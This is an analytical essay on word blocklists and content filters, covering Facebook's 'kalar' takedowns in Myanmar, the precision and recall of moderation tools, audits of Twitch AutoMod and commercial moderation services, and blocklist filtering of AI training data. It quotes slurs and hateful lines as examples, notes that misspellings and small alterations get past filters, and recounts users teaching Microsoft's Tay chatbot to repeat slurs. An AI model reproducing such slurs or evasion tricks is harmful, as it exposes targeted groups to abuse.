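# Word Blocklists and Content Filters as a Remedy for Social Harm, and the Potemkin-Village Objection

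## Word lists, content filters and the objection that they are a facade

A content filter automatically blocks or hides material. The simplest filters use a blocklist, a list of words or phrases, and block, hide or flag any post, search or AI prompt that contains one of them. Platforms, schools, publishers and AI companies use filters to reduce harms such as racism, abuse and self-harm. Critics reply that removing the words leaves the harm in place, and that the cleaner appearance makes people less inclined to address it. This reply can be called the Potemkin-village objection, after the sham settlements in an eighteenth-century Russian story.

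### The word "kalar" in Myanmar

In May 2017 Facebook took down large numbers of Burmese posts containing the word "kalar". The word traditionally meant a person of Indian origin, but Buddhist nationalists had turned it into a slur against Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. The same characters occur in the Burmese words for chair, split pea, camel and curtain. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) describes some of the removals. Facebook removed a post by someone who wanted to sit on a chair and eat split-pea curry, and another that criticised extreme nationalism. When the writer Aung Kaung Myat warned friends that the word was off limits, Facebook removed the warning and stopped him from posting for 24 hours. According to AFP's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*, dozens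 of users reported temporary bans, some for other words that merely contain the same sound.

Facebook's stated policy was narrower than its practice. In *Hard Questions*, Allan (2017), a Facebook vice president for policy, wrote that the company meant to remove "kalar" only where someone used it to attack a person or group. He admitted that Facebook had had trouble enforcing this policy but said it had since got it right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, disagreed, reporting in *Who Owns a Word?* that Facebook still often removed posts containing the word, whatever the context.

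The attacks on the Rohingya followed in August 2017. According to the chair of the UN's fact-finding mission, three-quarters of a million people fled to Bangladesh and at least 10,000 died (UN Geneva, 2018). The slur kept circulating. *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio, 2025) reproduces chain messages that spread on Facebook Messenger that September. One warned that "the Kalar" were planning a jihad, and a matching message, addressed to Muslims, warned of an "anti kalar movement". Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) describes more than 1,000 public items attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims that were still online in August 2018. One, by then a year old, began "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar".

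The case fits the objection only roughly. Facebook never made its Burmese content look clean, and a filter that removes a joke about curry but leaves up a call to kill is broken, so it is weak evidence against filters that work. Rio also holds that years of campaigning on Facebook by the military and by Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist organisation, helped create conditions that enabled the violence, though she cautions that it is difficult to tie the violence to individual posts. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) discusses the passage in which the UN mission described decades of systematic discrimination and called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate. If the speech did part of the damage, removing it early and competently might have prevented some.

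Nearly a decade later, the hatred is still on Facebook. Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, collected 232 Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026 that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. More than half attacked the Rohingya. Over half of the 232 were removed within a month, either by Facebook or by the users who posted them, before the group had reported any. More than a third stayed up after the group's reports and appeals. Slurs and mockery of people's identity were the most common form, while open incitement to imminent violence was very rare.

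### How a blocklist works

Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, uses the example of WordFilter, a blocklist published by Darius Kazemi, who builds automated social media accounts ("bots"). The list contains racial slurs, coarse sexual terms and insults to people's sex or sexual orientation, along with milder words such as "idiot" and "lunatic", and it gives every entry the same weight. It leaves out most ordinary swearing because Kazemi wanted to prevent accidental hate speech, not vulgarity.

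Next the software compares each text with the entries. It can look for whole words, or for a string of characters anywhere, including inside a longer word. WordFilter looks for strings anywhere, so it catches compounds like "bitchslap" but also rejects "snigger", "homology" and the English town of Scunthorpe. These three are false positives, harmless material that a filter blocks. Whole-word matching would allow Scunthorpe but also let the compounds through as false negatives, harmful material that a filter misses. Deliberate misspellings such as "v1agra" get past either method unless someone has listed them.

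Kazemi deliberately blocked more than necessary, because a bot can always produce another sentence and little is lost by discarding a harmless one. On a platform, where people write the sentences, the same setting removes harmless posts about chairs and split peas. Rio thinks the "kalar" takedown came from this kind of overly simple keyword detection. One Burmese user quoted by Global Voices suggested that the software check the neighbouring word before acting. He was otherwise pleased with the ban and thought it would teach the nationalists a lesson.

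After a match, the operator's rules determine what happens:

- Blocking stops the text from appearing at all, sometimes with a penalty for the author.
- Masking replaces the word, usually with asterisks, and lets the rest through.
- Flagging sends the text to a human reviewer.
- Hiding from search leaves the material where it is and returns nothing to anyone who looks for it.

Google Photos is an odd example of hiding a problem. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled Black people as gorillas. Three years later, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database, searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned no results, although the app could still find baboons and gibbons. Google confirmed that it was blocking several of the terms. In 2023 The New York Times published *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can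 Apple’s*.

### Classifiers and taboo lists

Many filters now use a classifier instead of a list or in addition to one. To build a classifier, people label a large number of texts as harmful or harmless, and a program learns which patterns go with each label. The program then scores each new text, and the filter acts on texts that score above a threshold set by the operator. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Since the score can reflect the whole sentence, a classifier can catch an insult made of innocent words. It can also make mistakes that a list would not. Gobo, a social media tool from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a "rudeness" filter built on a scoring system from Google's sister company Jigsaw. MIT Center for Civic Media's *Filtering Rudeness on Social Media* shows the filter marking friendly posts in African American English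 as "very rude", including one that cheered on a woman's financial success.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do a similar job. Veale had built a bot that recommended books through insulting comparisons. Its blocklist stopped a message containing the word "rape" but let through one about becoming "as emotional as a woman" after reading *Hamlet*. When Veale gave ChatGPT the *Hamlet* line, it identified and explained the stereotype. He tried only a handful of texts, enough to illustrate the difference but far too few to show how often a model is right.

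A taboo list, such as a newspaper's style rule, is a list of words that people are told not to use and that other people, rather than software, enforce. In 1972 the comedian George Carlin built a famous routine on seven words "you can never say on television". As Veale points out, the American broadcasting regulator had no such list. It relied on audience complaints, which left the networks to guess and to censor themselves. An editor who applies a taboo list can see that a word is part of a quotation or has an innocent meaning, as in "pricked a finger". The writer knows the rule and may come to agree with it or resent it. Evidence about what software does to text therefore doesn't settle what a taboo list does to people, or vice versa.

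Lists of one kind or the other turn up in a wide range of places:

- **Chat:** games and streaming services mask or hold back messages that contain listed words.
- **Hashtags:** platforms return few results or none for a listed tag.
- **Search:** a listed query comes back empty, as "gorilla" did.
- **Advertising:** a 2016 Coca-Cola campaign let customers put captions on animated images and refused "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco".
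- **School networks:** software stops pupils from opening pages, or alerts staff to searches, that contain listed terms.
- **AI prompts and outputs:** a filter checks the user's request before the model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it.
- **AI training data:** developers discard documents containing listed words, so that the model never learns from them.
- **Newsroom style rules:** editors strike out listed words by hand.

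Coca-Cola had not published its list, but the writer Ian Bogost worked out its contents by running an English dictionary through the app. Veale notes that operators usually keep such lists secret because anyone who knows the entries can word messages to avoid them.

### Expression, exposure and cause

Arguments about filters often confuse three things that a filter might change. Expression is what people, or programs, say. Exposure is how much harmful material people encounter. The root cause is the condition that produces the harm and would go on producing it if one outlet closed. In Myanmar, people wrote anti-Muslim posts (expression), other people read them (exposure), and long-standing discrimination and an organised propaganda effort lay behind both (cause).

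Exposure, expression and the public record can change separately. If a platform hides a comment from everyone except its author, exposure falls but expression does not change. Allan mentioned in 2017 that Facebook was experimenting with hiding the most obviously toxic comments. If a platform blocks a word in public posts but not in private messages, the public record improves but exposure may hardly change. Human Rights Myanmar observes that most people who engage with a post do so soon after it appears, so deleting it a week later improves the public record but does little to reduce exposure.

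Filters are most useful in cases like Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Veale thinks blocklists are heavy-handed and unworkable as a general policy, but grants that even a naive one would have caught Tay's slurs and that nobody should run such a bot without one. A list would have reduced the offensive content that Tay posted and its readers saw. It would not have changed the users' wish to make a chatbot say such things, but Microsoft didn't need it to do that.

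Platforms tend to publish a number that measures none of the three. Allan said Facebook was deleting about 66,000 posts a week that users had reported as hate speech. By his account, the figure included some mistaken removals, and it left out posts removed when Facebook closed a whole group or page. Such a count can rise because of more hatred, better detection or broader rules. Measuring exposure requires finding out how many people saw each post, and measuring the cause generally requires evidence from outside the platform.

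Exposure and cause are not always cleanly separable. When someone opens an abusive message, reading it is itself the harm, so preventing that is a complete success on that occasion, even if the sender's views don't change. But exposure to propaganda that prepares a public for violence also helps build the cause of that violence. Rio reports that Burmese opinion in 2017 overwhelmingly supported the army's use of force, and that many people justified it by narratives they had been fed on Facebook for years. A filter that kept exposure low for long enough might therefore weaken a cause of the violence. Anyone making the Potemkin-village objection has to deny this or show that the effect is small.

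### The story of the villages

In 1787 Catherine the Great travelled with her court and several foreign ambassadors through the southern lands that Russia had recently annexed. Grigory Potemkin, her former lover, governed the region. According to the story, he set up sham settlements along the river Dnieper, filled them with men dressed as peasants, and, once her barge had passed, had them taken apart and rebuilt overnight further downstream. Georg von Helbig, a Saxon diplomat who was not on the journey, put the story together from court rumour. Historians who have studied the letters and memoirs of the time regard it as largely or wholly a myth.

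The metaphor still works well enough despite that correction. Potemkin did decorate real towns for the visit, but he did so openly, and open decoration doesn't deceive anyone. In the same way, a filter becomes a facade in the damaging sense only when somebody mistakes it for a repair of the underlying harm.

Critics of filters use different terms. Fenwick McKelvey, in an essay for the SSRC, an American social science body, calls automated moderation a "symbolic barrier". Some critics of AI companies speak of "safety theater". The journalist George Packer and the philosopher Slavoj Žižek have made related complaints about taboo lists. The Potemkin label covers all of these arguments, and a given critic may accept only some of the premises.

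### The objection in six premises

Spelled out in full, the objection runs:

1. **A word is a poor sign of harm.** Hateful people can be polite, and harmless people use ugly words. VentureBeat's *To truly target hate speech, moderation must extend beyond civility* (2022) argues that moderators who look for profanity let courteous white supremacists thrive.
2. **Filters barely lower exposure.** People go on encountering about as much harmful material as before.
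3. **What a filter blocks reappears**, in another spelling, another word or another place. Global Voices predicted as much for "kalar", pointing to users of the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat who invent substitutes for censored terms.
4. **What a filter hides persists.** The prejudice or the despair carries on without the word.
5. **The clean surface displaces deeper remedies.** The people who could act on the cause see an improvement and turn to something else.
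6. **Only work on causes would help.**

The later premises on this list aren't needed to conclude that filters are weak. Premise 2 nearly amounts to that conclusion, and the poor fit between words and harm and the return of blocked material are both reasons to expect it. Premise 4 supports less than it seems to. If a prejudice persists behind a filter, the filter hasn't cured it, but it may still have spared many people a good deal of abuse. Even a weak measure can be worth having if it is cheap.

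"Filters are worse than nothing" is a much stronger claim. Let *b* be the harm that a filter prevents, *c* the harm it does directly, including by removing harmless speech, and *d* the harm that deeper remedies would have prevented if the filter had not displaced them. The filter is worse than nothing when *c* + *d* is greater than *b*. A small *b* is not enough to show this. A large *c* could be enough, and the users who lost their posts about chairs and peas might say that it was. But that is a complaint about clumsy censorship, and it would hold even if nobody mistook the filter for a solution. The facade argument depends on *d*, and therefore on premise 5.

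Premise 5 is true only if somebody could have supplied the deeper remedy, was willing to, and held back because of the filter. In Myanmar, there is little sign that Facebook was willing. According to Rio and Reuters, critics began warning the company in 2012 or 2013, and in early 2015 it had two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. This neglect began years before the "kalar" takedown, so the takedown can't have caused it, though it may have helped prolong it.

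Premise 6 is stronger than the objection needs. Displacement can do damage as long as work on causes is better than filtering, even if it isn't the only thing that works. Critics also disagree about what the causes are. Rio complains that Facebook's response did little about "root causes", meaning the coordinated groups that were abusing the platform, which Facebook could have pursued itself. McKelvey means generations of dispossession and racism, which no company could undo.

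Premises 2 and 5 are also in some tension. If a filter barely lowers exposure, the harm stays visible, and it's hard to see whom the facade deceives. Both premises can hold only if the people who meet the harm and the people who control the remedies see different things, which can happen even on the same page. When Reuters put the post about killing every "kalar" through Facebook's translation feature, the English came out as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Facebook said that it used a separate system to detect hate speech, but a manager in California who relied on the translation would have seen nothing to worry about where a Burmese reader saw a call for murder.

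## Why a listed word is a poor sign of harm

Blocking by word works well only if most harmful messages contain a listed word and few harmless ones do. Both conditions often fail. Someone can argue that one race is worth less than another in the vocabulary of a school essay. People also use slurs to report an attack, quote a novel, condemn the person who said the word, or greet a friend. The friendly use is often reclamation, in which the people a slur targets adopt it for themselves.

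British viewers and listeners find discriminatory language more of a problem than swearing, according to Ofcom's *Context and intent shape audience views on offensive language* (2026), a news release from the UK's communications regulator. The full study, Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), considers who said a word and why, as well as the word itself, which is all that word-matching software can check.

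### Harmless text that matches

The crudest false positives occur when a filter finds a listed word inside a harmless one. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, because in April 1996 the internet provider AOL's profanity filter stopped people in Scunthorpe from opening accounts. *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube*, by the American news organisation The Markup, describes a Google tool for advertisers that rejected any search containing "sex", even inside a longer word, which would exclude "Essex".

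Whole-word matching avoids this, but it doesn't help when the word itself has an innocent meaning. *Hate of the Nation* (Davey, Miller and Guhl, 2023), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study published by Ofcom, searched social media for words associated with hatred. "Coon" turned up in posts about cats, "tranny" in posts about car transmissions, and "paki" in posts in Filipino, where it means "please". The search also returned a museum's advertisement for an app based on *The Negro Motorist Green Book*, a historical travel guide.

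In other cases the word has its offensive meaning, but the message may still be harmless. Davey and colleagues found short messages in which a slur could have been either an insult or banter between members of the group it targets. Their analysts usually didn't know who had written a message or to whom, and they couldn't tell from the text alone.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a filter separates harmful material from harmless. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the filter blocks. A filter that blocks everything has perfect recall but very low precision, while blocking only a single, unmistakable threat gives perfect precision but almost no recall.

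Suppose people send 100,000 messages, of which 1% are hateful, and a filter catches 22% of the hateful messages and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 220 | 990 | 1,210 |
| Let through | 780 | 98,010 | 98,790 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The filter catches 220 hateful messages and misses 780. It also blocks 990 harmless ones, so only 220 of the 1,210 messages it blocks are hateful, a precision of about 18%. Precision is this low even though the filter wrongly blocks only one harmless message in a hundred.

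The reason is that hateful messages are rare. If *h* is the share of messages that are hateful, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks, then

precision = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

When *h* is small, the second term in the denominator can easily be much larger than the first. Raising recall to 100% in the example would raise precision only to about 50%. To reach 90% precision with a recall of 22%, the filter could block no more than about one harmless message in 4,000. The same arithmetic applies to school web filters and to lists that developers use to clean AI training data.

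The 1% is realistic, if anything too high. Hateful content usually makes up less than 1% of what people post, according to *Very Fine People* (Hemphill, 2022), a report for the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. However, researchers often test filters on collections that are half hateful. The filter in the example would have a precision of 96% on such a collection, and anyone who read only that figure would greatly overestimate the filter's precision on a platform.

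### Three million keyword matches

Davey and colleagues collected public messages from August 2022 that contained at least one of 334 keywords. The messages came from Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. To choose the keywords, they started with 633,408 messages by 768 accounts already identified as hateful and extracted the words that set hateful messages apart from the rest. They then ran a trial search for each word, and an analyst decided whether to keep it.

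The keywords matched 3,140,324 messages. Only 422,681 of these, or about 13%, were "plausibly hateful", a lenient standard that a message met if at least one reasonable reading of it was hateful.

The 13% comes from a classifier, which made plenty of mistakes of its own. On Twitter, the source of most of the material, about three in ten of the messages it marked as hateful turned out not to be when people read them. The researchers also took random samples of the keyword matches and judged them by hand:

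| Where the matches came from | Matches read | Plausibly hateful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| Twitter | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Reddit | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

These are small samples, and Davey and colleagues warn against using their data to compare how much hatred each platform has. They could collect almost everything public on Twitter but only posts from large pages and groups on Facebook, where their search tool also let in a lot of text in other languages. The results are still useful for judging the list, because the same 334 keywords were a good sign of hatred on a board where people use slurs routinely and almost no sign of it on Facebook's most popular pages. An operator can't assume that a list that worked on one platform will work on another.

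The comparison is a little unfair to blocklists, because the researchers deliberately searched for a broad set of words, including some, such as "mutt", that few operators would ban outright. A shorter list of unambiguous slurs would have had better precision but missed more.

The researchers could not measure what share of hateful messages the 334 keywords missed, because a message without any of those keywords never entered the collection. Any platform that finds its hate speech by keyword has the same problem, since its records will contain all the harmless messages that the list caught but none of the hateful ones that it missed.

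### What Google's list left out

A list contains only the terms that somebody thought to add. In November 2020 The Markup tested the blocklist that Google applied to advertisers' searches for YouTube videos to advertise on. The reporters could tell which terms were blocked because the underlying code differed between a blocked search and a search for gibberish, although both came back empty. Of 86 well-known hate groups, slogans, conspiracy theories and memes, Google had left 58 open, including "White power" and "blood and soil", a fascist slogan. Trivial changes to the wording got around most of the blocks.

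The reporters also tried 62 terms related to social and racial justice, most of them suggested by advocacy groups. According to The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021), Google had blocked a third of these, including "Black Lives Matter". An advertiser could search for "White power" but not for "Black power".

The Markup's *Google Has a Secret Blocklist that Hides YouTube Hate Videos from Advertisers* reports that, after the reporters presented their findings, Google blocked another 44 of the hate terms and said they should never have been searchable. After a second enquiry it blocked 11 more, leaving three unblocked. It also increased the share of justice terms it blocked from a third to more than 80%, adding "Black excellence" and "antiracism", and declined to explain why.

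Google can partly defend the list. Its advertising rules forbid targeting people by identity or belief, which might explain a block on "Muslim fashion". But the rules don't explain why "Christian fashion" stayed open until The Markup began showing its findings to experts, when Google blocked it too. Google later told The Markup (2021) that videos about Black Lives Matter and Black culture "can and do" earn advertising money. The list governed only what advertisers could search for, and Google said a separate check kept advertisements off hateful videos.

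Even a hateful slogan is a poor guide to what a video about it contains. Most of the top videos that Google suggested for the hate terms came from news organisations such as CNN, and some came from critics of the far right. Leaving "White power" open to advertisers therefore did less harm than it might seem, and blocking it cut them off from a good deal of journalism.

### Hatred in ordinary words

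Hemphill's study concerns harmful messages that a blocklist misses. She compared 510,000 ordinary Reddit comments with about 275,000 posts from Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, and 756,000 tweets from accounts in an "alt-right" network. The posts dated from 2015 to 2021.

The white supremacists on Stormfront swore less than the Reddit users, and profanities were among the words most typical of Reddit. A profanity filter applied to both sites would mostly have caught posts about games and films. "Negro" or "negroes" appeared in about 2% of Stormfront posts, but harsher slurs for Black people and Jews appeared in only a handful.

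Hemphill attributes the clean language partly to strategy, since white nationalists have openly discussed the need to look respectable. She could not see posts that Twitter had already deleted, so moderation might explain some of the politeness in her Twitter sample. She thinks this is unlikely, and Twitter's moderation couldn't explain the politeness on Stormfront.

But the study also contains the best evidence that words do carry information. "Jews" appeared in about one in 20 Stormfront posts and one in 10,000 Reddit comments. Stormfront users also attached "white" to nouns that other people don't, as in "white decline". A simple statistical model that Hemphill trained on words and two-word phrases could distinguish Stormfront posts from Reddit comments with 91% accuracy. The most informative term was "anti-white".

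None of those words could go on a blocklist, since banning "Jews" would silence Jews and banning "white" would be absurd. The model worked because it added up weak evidence from many words. It also had an easier task than a moderator does, because it could tell the two websites apart partly by topic, and Hemphill had no labels to show which individual posts were hateful. And 91% accuracy is less impressive when hatred is rare. If 1% of messages were hateful and the model was 91% accurate on both hateful and other messages, only about 9% of the messages it flagged would be hateful.

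### Classifiers that still rely on the word

Replacing a blocklist with a classifier helps only if the classifier has learned to use the rest of the sentence as well as the listed word. If most of the hateful examples in its training data contain slurs, it can score well by labeling any sentence with a slur as hateful, and learn little else.

Something like this seems to have happened at Twitch, a live video site where viewers comment in a chat. Its AutoMod tool holds suspect chat messages until the streamer or a moderator approves them. Twitch says AutoMod uses machine learning, and it lets streamers choose among five levels of strictness.

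Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod on channels that nobody else could see, so that no outsider had to read the messages. One automated account posted comments, a second recorded what got through, and a third monitored the messages that AutoMod had held back. Twitch kept banning the accounts, and the team ended up creating 30. They sent over 107,000 comments from four existing collections:

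- real social media posts that annotators had rated for offensiveness
- real tweets that express hatred indirectly, through stereotypes or insinuation
- indirectly hateful and harmless statements written by a language model
- sentences that people had written in order to fool hate-speech classifiers.

With all the discrimination filters at their strictest, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments. It did best on the sentences written to fool classifiers, catching 41%, but caught only 6.8% of the two collections of indirect hatred. Strictness made little difference. Going from the lowest active level to the highest raised the share of indirect tweets caught from 5.3% to 6.4%. AutoMod also blocked 16% of the harmless comments, so only 56% of the messages it blocked were hateful, in a set where roughly half of all messages were.

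Two smaller experiments show why a listed word is a poor sign of harm. In one, the researchers took 110 offensive jokes that AutoMod had let through, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of each group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then caught all 110, although the insult in each joke was the same.

In the other, they picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write harmless sentences containing them. Some were educational and others encouraging, such as one saying that all LGBTQ people should live freely. Twitch's rules explicitly allow sensitive words in an empowering context. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest.

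AutoMod also seems to judge each message on its own. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when the researchers sent them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones.

The 22% is not an estimate of how much abuse AutoMod stops in a typical chat, because three of the four collections consist of indirect or deliberately difficult material. AutoMod would do better against someone who just types slurs. Many of the harmless comments also came from the collection meant to fool classifiers, so the false positive rate in ordinary conversation would be below 16%. The experiment with the 110 messages is less affected by this problem, because only the name of the group changed and AutoMod reversed its decision every time.

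Other moderation services have problems similar to AutoMod's. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five services that companies offer to other websites, sending more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The table gives the error rates on two collections of text. One contains long comments with explicit hatred. The other, which the Twitch team also used, contains real, rated posts in which more of the hatred is implicit.

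| Service | Explicit: hateful missed | Explicit: harmless flagged | Implicit: hateful missed | Implicit: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 58% | 22% | 50% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28% | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| Perspective | 21% | 3% | 55% | 22% |

Google's service missed little hateful text, but only because it also flagged about half of the harmless text. All the other services missed many more hateful messages when the hatred was implicit. Amazon's service did well on explicit comments and tolerably on implicit ones, so the size of the problem depends a lot on the product.

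Perspective's scores depend heavily on the test data. Jigsaw, the Google sister company that makes it, reports near-perfect scores on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues got a similar result on the explicit comments, which Jigsaw had also published, but much weaker results on the other three collections. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful statements written by a language model.

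These services often treated the name of a group as if it were a slur. Hartmann and colleagues compared pairs of otherwise identical sentences, one naming a majority group and the other a minority. Replacing the majority term with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jews, half of which were harmless.

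The likely cause is the training data. In one collection, 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral name for a minority were labelled "hate speech". A program trained on such sentences will learn that "gay" is evidence of hatred. But pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" helped hateful sentences get through.

When the researchers read a sample of 1,086 missed messages, they found that spelling variations, the evasion people usually associate with filters, accounted for at most 3% of any service's misses, while implicit hatred accounted for 19% to 28%. The sentences came from research collections, not from users trying to beat those services, so the 3% figure is little evidence of how well deliberate misspelling would work for a determined evader. Small alterations to sensitive words did get most of them past AutoMod. But the sample does suggest that a filter could catch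 every odd spelling and still miss most of what it misses now.

### What lists are good for

Defenders of lists say they are fast, cheap, predictable and easy to inspect. Comparing a message with a few hundred entries takes almost no computing, which matters in a live chat where comments have to appear immediately. In 2024 Microsoft charged $0.40 for every 1,000 checks by its moderation service, and Perspective was free but accepted only one query a second. A list can run on the operator's own machine for practically nothing.

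A list also gives the same result every time, and anyone who has a copy can see why it blocked a message and delete the entry responsible. Classifiers are much harder to examine. To estimate which words had affected the five services' results, Hartmann and colleagues needed more than a million queries, including two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft.

Outsiders benefit from this only if the operator publishes the list. After The Markup's investigation, Google changed its advertising tool so that newly blocked terms produced the same response as gibberish, so nobody can now repeat the test.

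Blocklists work best where the listed words have few innocent uses. A children's game loses little by blocking the worst racial slurs, and there was no good reason for Tay to output them either. Twitch also seems to block some slurs outright. Some messages in the audit, most of them containing particular slurs, disappeared before they reached AutoMod, and Shukla and colleagues suspect a site-wide blocklist.

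Someone had to choose the words even for this early stage. With AutoMod's filter for race and religion switched off, the stage accounted for 37% of the successful detections of hatred against Black people, but only 6% of those against Jews and 9% of those against Muslims. The researchers attributed the difference to one notorious slur, by far the most common word in the messages that disappeared.

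A list can also serve as a first filter. Davey and colleagues discarded messages that contained none of several hundred slurs and aggressive terms, along with messages that a simple classifier judged harmless. This removed 21% of their material and lost only 3% of the hateful messages. They measured that loss on messages that had already matched one of their 334 keywords, so a list applied to unfiltered messages would lose more.

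How much precision a filter needs depends on what happens after a match. In the invented example, a moderator who read only the flagged messages would find a hateful one in every five or six, compared with one in a hundred when reading at random, which is a big improvement for someone with limited time. But a filter that blocked automatically would do serious harm to the 990 people whose harmless messages vanished or who lost their accounts. The first premise of the Potemkin-village objection, that a word is a poor sign of harm, is right about filters that block automatically but only half right about filters that flag, because an 18% chance that a message is hateful is a reason to look at it.

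### Whether language models close the gap

Large language models might escape the problem, as ChatGPT did with the *Hamlet* joke. In early 2025, Shukla and colleagues directly compared seven models with AutoMod. They gave the models Twitch's written rules and asked them to judge 10,000 comments, half of them hateful. The models received no examples to learn from and were not especially large, at 2 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They still caught more of the hateful comments than AutoMod did and balanced the two kinds of error better.

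The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so that comparison probably understates what a platform could do now. They probably no longer need a slur to recognise a racist joke. But a test set that is half hateful doesn't show how well a model would work when hateful messages are rare. If 1% of messages were hateful, and a model caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, only 48% of the messages it flagged would be hateful. To raise that to 90%, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 1,000. Running a large model on every message also costs much more than checking a list, although a platform could save money by sending only the doubtful ones to the model.

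A better model would not fix some of the errors if it still read each sentence in isolation, because the sentence alone doesn't contain enough information to judge it. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed samples of the services' mistakes by hand and marked between 9% and 18% of them "unsure", in some cases because they needed more context to tell whether the sentence was hateful. The analysts who worked with Davey had the same difficulty with slurs that might have been friendly.

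Platforms have more information than researchers do, including the rest of the conversation and the account's history. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which details about the sender and the setting improved the results. For reclaimed slurs, the most important detail is whether the writer belongs to the group the slur targets. A platform would have to guess this or ask users about their race, religion or sexuality.

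## Harmless speech that filters remove, and whose it is

AutoMod blocked harmless sentences on Twitch, including some that encouraged LGBTQ people, one of the groups it exists to protect. Critics think filters often silence the people they should protect. If so, the lost speech belongs in *c*, the harm that a filter does directly.

A filter can silence a group by blocking what its members write, because their dialect or slang resembles abuse, or by blocking what anybody writes about the group, because its name often appears in abuse. Researchers have found both, though the gaps between groups vary a lot from filter to filter and don't always run in the direction critics expect.

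### From search suggestions to training data

The clearest example is a list that the photo-licensing company Shutterstock first made to keep rude words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) offered the list to anyone who wanted to extend it or use it to liven up a game of Scrabble. The company admitted that the choice of words was subjective. Its test was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and it expected the answer to differ between cultures and languages.

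Mistakes do little harm when a list only controls suggestions, because a customer who gets no suggestion can still type the word. In 2019 Google researchers used the list much more harshly to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web pages for training language models. They removed any page that contained any word on the list, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019).

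In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without this step. The list, which includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, had cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million, removing 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

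The researchers used software to sort 100,000 of the pages the list had deleted into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. The remaining 69% of pages weren't necessarily harmless, since the list also targets hateful and obscene language.

The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. But in a small sample the researchers read, only 22% of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, so most of the sample was roughly the kind of page the list was meant to remove. The inoffensive or non-sexual pages included some about same-sex marriage and dating.

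The gap between dialects was much larger. The list deleted 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in what Dodge and colleagues call Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Nobody knew who had written the pages, so the researchers estimated each page's dialect from its words, using a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and American census data. This method may exaggerate the gap. If some listed words are more common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, a page containing them is more likely to be classified as African American English and is also certain to be deleted.

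African American English makes up 0.07% of the pages in C4. By the researchers' figures, restoring every page the blocklist deleted would raise that only to about 0.11%, so the blocklist isn't the main reason the dialect is so rare there.

Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on such data would work badly on text by and about minorities. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, looked for this kind of effect in models trained on Dolma, a later collection. How well the models predicted text containing a slang term was significantly related to a score for the quality of the writing, but not to how toxic a classifier judged the term to be. Filters that discard badly written pages may therefore remove more queer slang from training data than filters that look for offensive language.

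C4 is now seven years old, and developers often use classifiers instead of blocklists. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss family of open language models whose developers trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, then discarded the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores. A good classifier will keep a medical page that mentions sex, but a 5% quota removes the same share of a language's pages whether a tenth of them are abusive or almost none.

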